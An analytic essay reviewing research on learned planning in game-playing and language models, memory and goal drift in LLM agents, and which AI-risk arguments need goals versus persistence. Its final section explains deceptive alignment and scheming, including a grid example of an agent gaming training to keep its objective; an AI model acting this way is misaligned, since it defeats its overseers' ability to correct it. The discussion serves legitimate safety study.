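*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* describes a network whose training was model-free, meaning that it received only pictures of the board and rewards, not the rules. The network earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it put on a target, and it lost 0.1 for every step, so a level finished in 30 steps was usually worth 10 + 4 − 3 = 11 points. After two billion steps of training, it solved 99.3% of ordinary test levels and 76.6% of a harder set.

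The design, called DRC(3,3), comes from Arthur Guez and colleagues (2019). It is a form of LSTM whose memory is laid out like the board. Each of its three layers has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid with one number for every square. The network runs through its layers three times before each move, then carries its memory over to the next move.

Guez's team found that the network solved more levels when it saw the opening position several times before it had to move. A planner would benefit from this extra time, but a collection of learned rules of thumb might too.

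### Reading a plan and changing it

A probe is a simple program trained to predict one fact from a network's activity. The Sokoban team recorded the numbers the network computed for each square during play, and noted which way a box next left that square, if one did. The probe learned a set of weights for each possible answer (up, down, left, right or never) and chose the answer with the highest weighted sum of those numbers. It predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened.

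A successful probe shows that information is present, but not that the network uses it. You can predict when a car will stop from its fuel gauge, but pushing the needle to "full" won't keep the car running. Researchers therefore change the activity that the probe reads and check whether behaviour follows. Suppose a probe reads two numbers, 2 and 1, and its weights for "up" are 3 and 4. Its score for "up" is 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10. The smallest edit that raises the score to 30 adds 2.4 to the first number and 3.2 to the second. If the network uses this information, a box on the corresponding square should now move up.

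The team did this with four probes. The prediction score is out of 100 and takes account of both misses and false alarms.

| What the probe predicts | Prediction score | Edits that changed the action as intended |
|---|---|---|
| which way a box will leave a square | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| which way the player will move from a square | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| which box the player will push next | 74.2 | 5.5% |
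| which target the player will fill next | 54.3 | 4.6% |

The probe for the next box predicted fairly well, but editing the activations it reads had almost no effect. Edits to the box directions worked about half the time, and some of the failed edits would have pushed a box into a dead end if they had worked. When the team tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked, the success rate rose to 82.5%. Once the edits stopped, the network usually switched from a bad plan to a better one.

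In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) say that to count as planning, an agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. They trained their own network of the same design and built levels with a short route and a long one. Without intervention, the network took the short route. They then edited its memory to mark the squares on the short route as "never" and the start of the long route as the way to go. Edits to the third layer sent the player the long way in 98.8% of cases and a box the long way in 80.6%. Random edits of similar size did so in 27.8% and 4.1% of cases, respectively.

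Their evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker, because it comes from inspecting examples. In one, the decoded plan began with an appealing but blocked route and then changed to a longer one that worked. They also tested versions of the network saved during the first 50 million steps of training. The easier it was to read a plan from a version's memory, the more that version gained from extra time.

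### Walking in circles to gain time

The trained network sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, mostly in the first few steps of a level. A four-step circle loses only 0.4 points, while a bad push can lose the 10 points for finishing the level.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* calls this behaviour pacing and gives several reasons to think that it gives the network more time to compute. When a circle began, the decoded plan scored 51 for accuracy, compared with 68 at similar moments in other levels. The score then rose by 0.96 points per step during circles and 0.60 outside them. Making the network wait for six steps at the start of a level removed about 75% of the early circles. Versions trained with a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving replaced many of their circles with waiting.

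The network doesn't seem to represent that it is pacing. A probe trained to detect this scored 31, not far above the 12.8 it would have scored by always answering "yes". Gaining time may therefore be an implicit goal.

### Where the plan is stored

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues found the plan without using probes. They inspected all 96 of the network's channels and found that 59 store future paths. For example, a high value at a square in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will move right.

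They then tested what the network needs to carry over between moves by erasing the values that channels had kept from the previous step, while letting those channels recompute what they could from the current picture. Doing this to the 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing only 37 of the path channels, chosen at random, still reduced it by 41.3%. Much of the persistent internal state this network relies on is therefore a plan.

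Editing the channels directly also changed behaviour more reliably than editing through probes. Direct edits succeeded 86.3% of the time for boxes and 53.2% for the player, compared with 82.5% and 20.7% for edits through probes. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes had also given weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

The network extends its plan using kernels, small sets of fixed weights that it applies at every square. In a simplified example, a row of five squares has a box on square 1 and a target on square 5. The network first marks square 1 in its "right" channel, because the box is there, and square 4, because a push from there reaches the target. One kernel extends the plan forwards from square 1 to square 2, and another extends it backwards from square 4 to square 3. The two ends now meet, completing the plan. If square 3 were a wall, it would receive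 a negative value, which the kernels would pass back along the row until it cancelled the route. Where two routes leave the same box, the stronger mark suppresses the weaker.

These kernels contain part of a forward model, since they encode that a box pushed right moves one square to the right and that walls block it. The network learned this from rewards alone. It stores this knowledge in its fixed weights and the plan for a particular level in its state.

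Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimiser, a kind of learned optimiser described by Hubinger and colleagues. This seems only partly right. The network does choose between competing routes, and the strength of a mark is somewhat like a score. But the marks don't get weaker as a route gets longer, even though the network loses points for every step. It tends to take short routes because their two ends meet sooner. The earlier Sokoban study also looked for a stored value for each candidate plan and didn't find one. The network plans, but it's less clear that it scores its plans against an explicitly represented objective, as Hubinger's definition requires.

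### Chess moves in a single pass

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network that proposes moves for the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, with the engine's search program switched off. The network takes a position, passes it once through 15 layers, and gives a probability for every legal move. It normally receives some earlier positions as well, but Jenner's team retrained it to use only the current one (*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, 2025), which makes it a reactive system.

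In one of Jenner and colleagues' puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, its activity for h4 should affect whether it chooses the knight move. They tested this with activation patching. They ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered board, then copied the activity for a single square from the second run into the first.

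They did this for 22,500 puzzles. Patching the square where the third move would land, in the tenth layer, would reduce a 50% probability of the correct first move to 13%. Patching the most influential of the squares with no obvious role in the puzzle would reduce it only to about 37%. A probe could also read the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. The puzzles were ones that this network solves and a weaker one doesn't, so the results show that this network can look ahead but not how often it does.

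However, the network's training did involve planning. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) explain in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* that the network learned to match the choices of a search program, which explored possible continuations and recorded how often it visited each move. The network's look-ahead may therefore be a compressed copy of that search.

Sandmann and colleagues also found 8,648 puzzles in which the network's intermediate layers found the winning move but its final output was a different one. The network's look-ahead still worked in these puzzles, but later layers overrode it with safer moves, often where the solution required a sacrifice. In 97% of cases, the network estimated its winning chances as higher after the correct move than after the move it chose. Steering the network away from safe play recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions. A network can therefore predict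 the right continuation and still choose another move because of a general preference for safe play.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its activity at earlier tokens remains available while it writes later ones, but only the text has to persist, because the model could recompute all of that activity from the text.

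Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, recounts an experiment by Jack Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The team gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features (patterns of activity that researchers have linked to concepts) for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. Suppressing those features and adding one for "green" changed the final word, but only when the team did so at the line break. Across 25 poems, adding a feature for a chosen word made the line end with that word 70% of the time. The team found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined.

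*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) divides this ability into forward planning, in which an internal representation causes the model to produce a particular word later, and backward planning, in which the representation also shapes the words that lead up to it. Claude did both. The Qwen-3 models in the study, which have up to 14 billion weights, mostly rhymed without backward planning. They wrote most of the second line before retrieving the sound from the end of the first. Changing the stored sound made the larger models switch to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, but the words they wrote before the new rhyme did not make it any easier to reach.

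*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) found that a probe at the line break could predict the coming rhyme in Gemma-3-27B, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. Ma and Rui then replaced each model's activity at the line break with activity from a poem that had a different rhyme. In Gemma, up to 63% of the completed lines took the other rhyme, but in Qwen and Llama almost none did, a difference that probes alone would have missed. Qwen and Llama kept using the last word of the first line instead.

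Jacopin looked for the effect in four smaller models, with 0.6 to 2.6 billion weights. Replacing all the activity at the line break changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when Jacopin left the activity unchanged. Adding a feature for a chosen word at the line break usually made the new line start with that word and did not affect the rhyme. Jacopin treats these results as a limit on where the Claude result applies rather than a refutation, since the models and the tools for finding features were both much smaller.

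### Prediction without a goal

Other networks make detailed forecasts that don't serve any goal. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next symbol from a source with hidden states. An ideal observer of such a source keeps a belief state. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) explains that the observer updates this state after each new symbol.

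A simple source repeats 0, then 1, then a digit that is randomly 0 or 1. An observer who has just started watching and seen "01" knows that the next digit is random and the one after that is 0. An observer who has seen "10" can't tell which of the two digits was random. For this observer too, the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the one after that has a 75% chance of being 1. The two observers make the same prediction about the next digit but have different belief states.

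Training rewards only predicting the next symbol, so a network could treat such cases alike. Shai and colleagues tested this with a more complicated source that has 36 belief states. The distances between the network's representations of these states closely matched the distances between the states themselves, with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit. They matched differences in next-symbol predictions much less closely, with an R² of 0.31. The network had kept information about the further future, much as the causal states of an ideal predictor do. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) shows that such a belief is enough to calculate the probability of a continuation of any length. In related experiments, *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) found that networks with random weights don't have this structure, so it comes from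 training.

Shai and colleagues read the beliefs with linear regression, which, like a probe, doesn't show how the network uses them. Even if the network uses them for every prediction, it isn't planning and has no forward model, because it has no actions to compare. It also has no preference for one sequence of symbols over another.

### Recurrence, task or training?

Planning doesn't seem to require recurrence, meaning persistent state that a network updates at every step. The 2024 Sokoban study also trained a ResNet, which carries nothing from one move to the next. A probe could still predict its box moves 50 steps ahead with about 80% accuracy, because the network rebuilt its plan from each new picture. The study didn't edit this plan, so the probe can't show that the network follows it, but Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a ResNet. Recurrence does seem to help,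 since the ResNet solved 59.4% of the harder levels and the recurrent network solved 76.6% with less than half as many weights. The ResNet also can't benefit from pacing, because it carries nothing between moves.

Recurrence isn't sufficient either. The networks that Li and colleagues trained on the T-maze carried little along the corridor besides the sign.

The task better explains whether a network learns to plan. In Sokoban, a player who pushes a box without thinking ahead can get stuck, whereas a poet can often find a rhyme near the end of a line. Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen-3 models a simpler task that does require looking ahead. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose "a" or "an" before it writes the noun. The two smallest models always chose "a", but the 14-billion-parameter model usually chose "an" when the noun required it. Its features for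 "accountant" were active before it wrote the article, and switching them off made "an" less likely.

But the task can't be the whole explanation, because both models were writing couplets and only Gemma used the rhyme at the line break. Size doesn't explain the difference, since the Llama model was more than twice as large. *What's the plan?* (2026) also found that researchers could steer the rhyme from the line break in Gemma2 9B, a much smaller model, but not in Llama 3.1 8B.

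Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the training method matters. A language model learning from existing text always receives the correct previous words, even where it would have written something else. A model that would have written "a" before "accountant" sees "an" and continues from there, so it never has to deal with its mistake. The Sokoban network had to deal with its mistakes, because a box it had pushed into a corner stayed there and it could no longer earn the points for finishing. This pressure would also explain why the network learned to pace.

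Training pressure of this kind, on tasks where early mistakes are serious and hard to undo, seems to best explain why the Sokoban networks plan. This explanation is less certain for language models, because none of these studies varies the training while keeping the model and the task the same. A direct test would train two copies of one model to write couplets, one on existing poems and the other with rewards for its own finished lines, and then replace the activity at the line break in both.

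## What do language-model agents with memory carry forward?

A deployed language-model agent combines a model with a program that calls it over and over. The program gives the model some text, carries out the action the model proposes, such as a web search or an edit to a file, and adds the result to the text for the next call. Information can persist in four parts of such an agent:

| Part | What it holds | How long it lasts |
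|---|---|---|
| Weights | whatever training stored | until someone retrains the model |
| Context | the text the model receives, including instructions, messages and results | until the session ends or the program shortens it |
| Cached activations | the model's intermediate results for text it has already processed | as long as the program keeps reusing that text |
| Notes and databases | facts, plans and records the agent has saved | across sessions, until something deletes them |

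A deployed model's weights usually stay fixed, so they are parameters rather than state. Cached activations usually add no state either, because they only save time. They would become separate state only if the program deleted the text and kept the activations. Agents still rely heavily on the cache. In *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), where coding agents built browser games from scratch, each game brought in an average of 2 to 7 million tokens of new text, and the agents reread 39 to 49 times that amount from the cache.

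*Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes three operations on an agent's memory. Formation selects what to save from the latest step, evolution merges it with what is already stored, and retrieval selects what the model should see next. The agent then chooses an action based on its observation, the retrieved memory and the task. The paper's formula lists the task separately from the memory, so an agent's memory need not include its goal.

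### The model and the loop

Given the same context, a language model with fixed weights always assigns the same probabilities to the next token. The program running the model draws a token from those probabilities, adds it to the context and calls the model again. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024) proves that the probabilities for the next context depend only on the present one. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) makes a similar point about a model limited to K tokens of context. If K were three and each word were one token, "the old dog" followed by "barked" would become "old dog barked", and "the" could no longer affect later predictions. State therefore persists through the loop in which the program feeds the model's output back to it.

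This kind of model can't privately keep a number in mind as a person can, because it has nowhere to keep it except the text. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, told 17 models to think of a whole number from 1 to 10. They then asked whether it was 1, whether it was 2, and so on, in 200 separate trials for each number. If a model had picked one number each time, its rates of "yes" for the ten numbers would add up to 1. For 11 of the models, the total was below 0.05 because they almost always answered "no". One version of GPT-4o had a total of 1.085, but this changed to 2.18 for the range 1 to 3 and 0.08 for 1 to 20.

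Even a total of exactly 1 wouldn't show that a model had stored a number. A model that always picked 7 would pass, because it would recompute the same answer from its weights and the text each time. But it couldn't pick 7 in one conversation and 4 in another if the two texts were identical.

*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026) describes a game hosted by GPT-5.1. The model said it was thinking of a five-letter word and ruled out the letter A. When the player asked it to be honest, it replied that it had no word stored anywhere. A model's account of itself is weak evidence, but this one is consistent with how the system works.

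Some language models have a recurrent hidden state, which they update with each token. In a state space model, the new state is h(t) = A·h(t−1) + B·x(t), where x(t) is the latest input and A and B are fixed. *State space models can express n-gram languages* (2023) expands this into a weighted sum of past inputs. If A is 0.5 and B is 1, the inputs 1, 0, 1 leave a state of 1 + 0 + 0.25 = 1.25, while 0, 0, 1 leave a state of 1, even though the last input is the same.

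If the program deletes such a model's old text, some trace of that text remains in the model's state. People can't read the trace as they can read a transcript, and because the state has a fixed size, it loses detail as the text gets longer. Nothing in the equation makes the state a target or a forecast.

### Three assistants

Imagine three copies of one assistant, with the same model and the same program. Each has saved a single note, which can change its response to the same message:

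| Saved note | Message | Response because of the note |
|---|---|---|
| The user is in Nairobi. | "Book my call for nine." | books it for nine in Nairobi |
| Finish the sales report. | "You have a free hour." | works on the report |
| If I send the report late, the client will miss a board meeting. | "Can the report wait until Monday?" | advises against waiting |

All three have persistent internal state, but only the second has stored a goal, and only the third has stored a forecast. The second one's note can pass the working test for an explicit goal, since someone could replace "sales report" with "tax return" and the same model would start on the tax return. The third one's forecast isn't a forward model, because it covers a single action and can't be used to predict what would happen if the assistant sent a rough draft on time.

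Even if the notes contain no forecast, the model may make one during a session. If the first assistant's user wants to call a colleague in New York, the model may work out that nine in the morning in Nairobi is the middle of the night there, and suggest another time. That forecast won't outlast the session unless the program saves it. Goals can also arrive with each message, as the desired temperature did in the heater control that stored nothing. *Artificial Id* (2026) observes that research on persistent agents typically extends their state across sessions while people still supply the tasks.

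In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) gave agents no task. Six models each ran three times for ten cycles, with a memory that lasted from cycle to cycle and a prompt that told them to do what they wanted. In seven of the eighteen runs, the agents produced projects, such as a new search algorithm inspired by ants. In four they ran experiments on their own behaviour, and in seven they explored philosophical questions about their own nature. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 chose projects every time, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 always chose philosophy. That consistency suggests that the choice came largely from the weights and that the memory then carried it forward. But the prompt also told the agents that they had to choose what to explore, so the experiment doesn't show that memory by itself gives an agent goals. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) describes another agent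 that sets its own tasks and keeps files between runs, but its designers also built task-setting into the loop.

One of Szeider's agents also stored a forecast as part of its persistent state. It predicted that it would begin its next cycle by messaging the operator, but it instead began by rereading its notes about itself.

### Losing track of the task

An agent needs to remember only what affects its future answers. Mehrotra, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Dude, Where's My State?*, calculate the minimum memory by grouping all histories that call for the same answers from now on. If there are N groups, the agent must carry log₂ N bits. In their example, an agent has investigated a time-zone bug and still has to report only which file to edit and whether the corrected times should include a time zone. The six possible investigations lead to four different pairs of answers, so the agent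 needs log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

This is the definition of state from automata theory, limited to what can be asked in one task. The calculation leaves out anything the agent receives separately, such as the task description, so the two bits contain neither the goal nor a forecast.

Mehrotra and colleagues then tested what happens when required information is missing. In one task, agents had to recall earlier values but could keep only four of the eight they might need. On the affected steps, four models averaged 11.3% accuracy. Restoring the missing value raised this to 100%, while adding an irrelevant value of the same length reduced it to 0%. In another task, having enough space wasn't sufficient. The agent could hold all 16 values it might need, but a rule that discarded the least recently used values scored 41%, compared with 93% for keeping the latest 16.

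An agent can also have the right information in its context and fail to use it. For example, its context might show that a guest list has grown from 40 to 60, yet it still orders the amount of food it calculated for 40. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) call this state drift in *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*. They gave the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash 306 questions along with every fact it needed, and it got 36 wrong. AI judges from two model families agreed that 16 of those failures were state drift. The true number may be lower, since human annotators tended to find less state drift than the AI judges did. On the team's own benchmark of 234 long conversations, a memory system that recorded how facts depended on each other got 36.3% of answers right, compared with 20.5% for the best alternative using the same model.

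In *Remember When It Matters*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added a helper model that kept notes on the task and inserted a reminder into the main agent's context when it judged one useful. The helper raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate on command-line tasks from 37.6% to 45.9%. On customer-service tasks, the success rate rose from 55% to about 61%, but it also reached 60.8% with a helper that kept no notes, although that version did worse on the airline tasks. The helper was Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model than the main agent, so much of the customer-service improvement may have come from its advice rather than from the notes.

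Running out of context doesn't fully explain these failures. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes a test in which agents ran a simulated vending-machine business, in runs of more than 20 million tokens. Every model went badly off course in some runs, with no clear link to the context filling up.

If an agent plans from its record of the world, errors in the record should come before errors in its actions. Song and Cai (2026), in *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, checked this in three simulated worlds, where agents moved objects between rooms, found their way through locked doors or chained software tools together. At each step, the agent used one model call to choose an action and write down its expected effects, and another to update a written record of the current situation. It carried this record forward from step to step but made new predictions each time.

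The researchers compared the record with the true situation at every step. Claude Haiku 4.5 always succeeded at the object-moving task with few things to track and always failed with 20 or more. Near the point where the success rate dropped sharply, the record became mostly wrong before the first invalid action in 71% to 78% of failed runs, across all three worlds and two models. Both events happened at the same step in most of the others, and the invalid action came first in at most 3%. The record's typical lead was two steps.

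This order is consistent with planning failing because the record has failed, but it doesn't prove it, since a difficult stretch of the task could disrupt both. Mehrotra and colleagues have stronger causal evidence, because the errors disappeared when they restored the missing information. However, their agents were doing recall and arithmetic, not route planning.

### Goal drift

An agent can lose track of its goal as well as of facts. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The instructions set a goal, such as minimising the emissions of the companies in the fund, and staff and investors sent messages urging the agent to act against it. The drift score is how much the share of the budget invested in stocks that fit the goal falls under this pressure. If an agent invests 80% of its budget in such stocks without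 pressure and 60% with it, the score is 0.2.

When the instructions merely stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for reducing emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 for making a profit. Telling the agent that this was its only goal greatly reduced drift. In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profit temporarily and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profit. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted in what it bought, though it sometimes failed to sell a few stocks left over from the first phase.

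The drifting agents still had their original goal in the context. Drift was much lower when the researchers replaced the temporary phase with a single token repeated to the same length, so the goal's distance from the latest message wasn't the main problem. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with random strings, drift grew with the number of such replies. Arike and colleagues suggest that agents copy the pattern of their own past behaviour, but most of the correlations behind this explanation weren't statistically significant.

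*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models kept to the profit goal almost perfectly for 30 steps under the same kind of pressure. But when these models took over partway through a run from GPT-4o mini, which had already drifted, several continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the experiments.

They also ran, in effect, the working test for an explicit goal. After 15 steps, they changed the goal in the agent's instructions from profit to low emissions and left the rest of the context alone. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, although Sonnet usually switched when it reasoned before answering. For the models that failed, the instruction was a readable goal that didn't control their choices. Their record of past trades presumably controlled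 those choices instead, though nobody had written it as a goal.

Arjmandi (2026) reports a more dramatic result in *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*. The agent plays puzzle games with the help of ordinary code that stores a plan and presents it to the model. Without this store, the agent's rate of abandoning the plan rose from 0% to 100%. That figure comes from two scorable runs of one game, and no agent completed a level in any of the 52 runs. The increase was also almost inevitable, because the code still worked out a plan for scoring but never showed it to the agent. The result shows that the plan was in the store, but it doesn't show that the model forgot a goal.

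The most recent agents seem to keep their goals well when nobody pressures them to change course. The builds in *3D GameDev Arena* took hours and around a thousand model calls, and the program condensed the context several times. An AI reviewer judged that 96% to 100% of the sampled actions still served the assigned game. But on the largest games, the share of GPT-6.1 Sol's actions that followed its original plan fell to 91.4% in the last quarter of the run, mostly because the agent had taken on additional work approved after it wrote the plan. Goal retention stayed at 100%, so an agent can revise a stored plan and still keep its goal.

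### Are an agent's notes part of the agent?

Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* that agents' memory is mostly external to the model, whereas a cognitive system would maintain a state that keeps evolving inside it. On this view, most of what these agents carry forward isn't internal state. The first assistant, for example, doesn't remember that its user is in Nairobi, because its program supplies that fact again every time.

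That is true if the boundary encloses only the model, which is then a reactive system. But Ashby's example of the magnetic tape applies here too, and if the boundary also encloses the program and the notes, the system has persistent internal state. Mehrotra and colleagues draw the boundary this way, counting external files and any memory the agent can retrieve as part of what it retains. The handovers from GPT-4o mini support this choice, because the drift continued after a different model took over. Describing the model alone would leave out what persisted.

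A reasonable rule is to count records as part of the agent if the agent both writes and later reads them. This excludes a railway timetable that the agent reads every day but doesn't write. Counting such sources would make much of the world internal to the agent. The rule is less helpful for a database that ten agents share, where it may make more sense to treat the whole team as the system.

The push-button lamp's update rule uses its bit at every step, while a note has an effect only if the program retrieves it and the model then acts on it. Fan and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both found cases where the model failed to act on a retrieved note. Notes do have an advantage over the text of a conversation, because the program can hide them from the user. An agent that saved its secret word in a private file could host hangman honestly, even though the model inside it still couldn't retain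 a secret word without the file.

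## Which arguments about AI risk need goals or foresight, and which need only persistence?

Some arguments about AI risk describe a system that has a goal and works out how to protect it. Others assume only that something a system did or recorded earlier affects what happens later. An agent that can keep a secret word in a private file could also keep a secret plan there, but it would first have to form the plan, and having the file isn't enough for that.

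| Argument | Goal it assumes | Prediction it assumes | What has to persist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive alignment | one that outlasts a training update | training will change the system, then stop | the goal |
| Scheming | one that outlasts the current training episode | doing well in training will bring power later | the goal |
| Errors in memory | none | none | a record that the system reuses |
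| Feedback with users | none | none | the users' habits |
| Learners that shift their own inputs | none | none | learned settings and the effects of past actions |

### Waiting for training to end

In deceptive alignment, a learned optimiser does what training rewards only to stop training from changing its objective. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger and colleagues give three conditions for this:

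- The system's objective extends beyond the next update to its weights.
- It can model the fact that training selects it for some objective, and has some idea of what that objective is.
- It expects the threat of modification to go away eventually.

One example is an agent on a three-by-three grid. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. The agent runs five times, and training can change it only after the first two runs. If it goes to B on the first run, training replaces its objective, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A on the first two runs, training leaves its objective alone and it can go to B on the other three.

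The argument fails if any of the conditions is missing. An agent goes straight to B if it cares only about the present run or doesn't know that its choices affect how training changes it. An agent that expects training to last forever gains nothing by waiting.

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) defines scheming as doing well in training in order to gain power later. A schemer must understand that it is a model in training and know what training rewards. It must care about what happens after the current episode, which Carlsmith defines as the period over which training actively pressures the model to optimise. It must also believe that a high reward now will help it, or other AIs, gain power later. Carlsmith put the chance of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model that understands its situation, is somewhat more capable than humans, and was trained with standard methods on varied long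 tasks. The estimate assumes that the AI plans using a model of the world.

Persistent state alone doesn't give an assistant a goal that extends past the episode or an expectation about training. An assistant with a note that its user is in Nairobi has neither, and more notes like it wouldn't change that. A note about how training works could help an agent understand its situation, but the agent would still need a reason to care and a way to predict the consequences of its choices.

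These arguments also don't require memory of earlier episodes. The goal has to persist from one update to the next, but the weights can store it, and the agent can work out everything else again each time, as the chess program does with its plans. Hubinger and colleagues point out that the reasoning applies as well to a series of agents connected by updates as to a single lasting agent, if each agent in the series can predict how its behaviour will affect the next.

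The agent on the grid might not know which run it is on. If it chose between A and B by tossing a coin each time, it would reach B 1.125 times on average, slightly more than the single visit it gets by always choosing B. So it still has some incentive to choose A some of the time. State that lasts between episodes would help the agent, because it could build on its earlier thinking and might come to understand training before training corrected its objective.

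It is less clear where a goal that extends past the episode would come from. Carlsmith notes that goals don't come with time limits by default. A model trained to solve maths problems in five minutes might still care whether a problem gets solved next year. But if it spent that time writing a letter urging the world to solve the problem, training would penalise it. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, adds that scheming takes extra reasoning, which might fade if the model never uses it in training.

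Memory matters more after training. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* considers AIs that mainly want to score well on their current task. One copy might adopt an ambitious long-term goal, by chance or because somebody gave it an ambitious task, and pass it on through memory files that other copies read. Suppose a copy adopts such a goal in one session out of 10,000. Without shared memory, the other 9,999 sessions are unaffected, but with it the goal could spread to every later session. Redwood Research acknowledges that this argument is speculative. The memory file doesn't create the goal, but it means the goal might have to arise only once.

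### Mistakes that reproduce themselves

Suppose a delivery agent wrongly notes that a warehouse's north gate is locked, and uses the south gate from then on. Later it reviews its trips, finds that every successful delivery went through the south gate, and writes a new rule to go that way. Deleting the original note will no longer correct the error, because the agent will still have the rule.

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction. They compared several kinds of memory, using three language models on simulated household chores, online shopping and science tasks. Some agents stored the rules they had inferred. Others stored only records of what had happened, wrote guidance for a new task when it seemed useful, and then discarded it. These record-only agents did better than rule-only agents in all nine combinations of model and task. With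 Llama-4-Scout on the science tasks, they succeeded 30.6% of the time, compared with 18.9% for rule-only agents, 7.2% for agents that stored both rules and records, and 9.4% for a basic agent without these memories.

These results show that stored rules can do harm, but they don't show that reproduced errors cause it, since guidance written for a particular task may fit that task better. The more direct evidence that errors are reproduced is an association between earlier rules and later ones. Discarding the guidance wouldn't fully break the loop, because the delivery agent's records would still be full of trips through the south gate.

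Errors can also build up when an agent keeps rewriting one file. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) started with 19 abstract grid puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory. The model then kept a file of lessons and updated it after each puzzle, with the correct solutions available. After ten rounds, it solved 52.6% of the same puzzles. When it drew its lessons from all the puzzles in a single update, it still solved every one.

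The fall from 100% probably exaggerates the damage, because the researchers had picked puzzles the model had already solved. On a wider set of 33 puzzles, the model averaged 58.5% without memory and 38.5% after ten rounds of updates. More capable models had the problem too. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 full control of its own memory, its accuracy rose from 78% to 80%, then fell to 68% by step 400. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58%, then fell to 48%, which was still better than its score without memory.

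Other studies describe similar loops. *KEEPER* (2026) uses the term "self-consistency bias" for false claims that survive because an agent writes each version of its memory from the previous one. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) reports that a driving agent's performance dropped rapidly within 500 runs when its starting memory contained noise.

The agents in these studies had tasks, and some may have planned, but the loop requires only that a record affects an action and that the action affects the next record. A program that always takes the action with the highest score in a table of cached values can get stuck in the same way. If one unlucky result gives an action a low score, the program may never try that action again and so never correct the score.

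### Feedback between a system and its users

The loop can also run through people. A news site might show each reader the topic they click on most. If reading about football makes someone more interested in it, the site will soon show them little else. Even a reactive program could do this, because the state that changes is in the reader.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) point out in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* that a program that predicts clicks can become more accurate either by learning to predict its readers better or by changing them so that they are easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues call any change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs "auto-induced distributional shift". Such changes can be good, as when a collision alarm changes its inputs by preventing crashes. The researchers wanted to know when a learner would exploit these shifts even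 though its designers had tried to remove the incentive.

Their clearest test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous choice. The rewards are:

| Last choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current reward by 0.5 and lowers the next step's reward by 1. An agent that always defects averages −0.5 per step, while one that always cooperates averages 0. The agent receives no observations, and its policy is one adjustable number that sets its chance of defecting. Its learning rule uses only the current reward, so it should learn to defect. When Krueger and colleagues trained agents with this rule alone, the agents almost always learned to defect.

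The researchers then added an outer layer called population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, judged by their reward on the latest step. A learner that has been cooperating usually gets 0 or 0.5 on that step, while a defecting one usually gets −0.5 or −1, so the outer layer tends to copy cooperators. With large populations and frequent copying, the learners often ended up cooperating, although their own learning rules still favored defecting.

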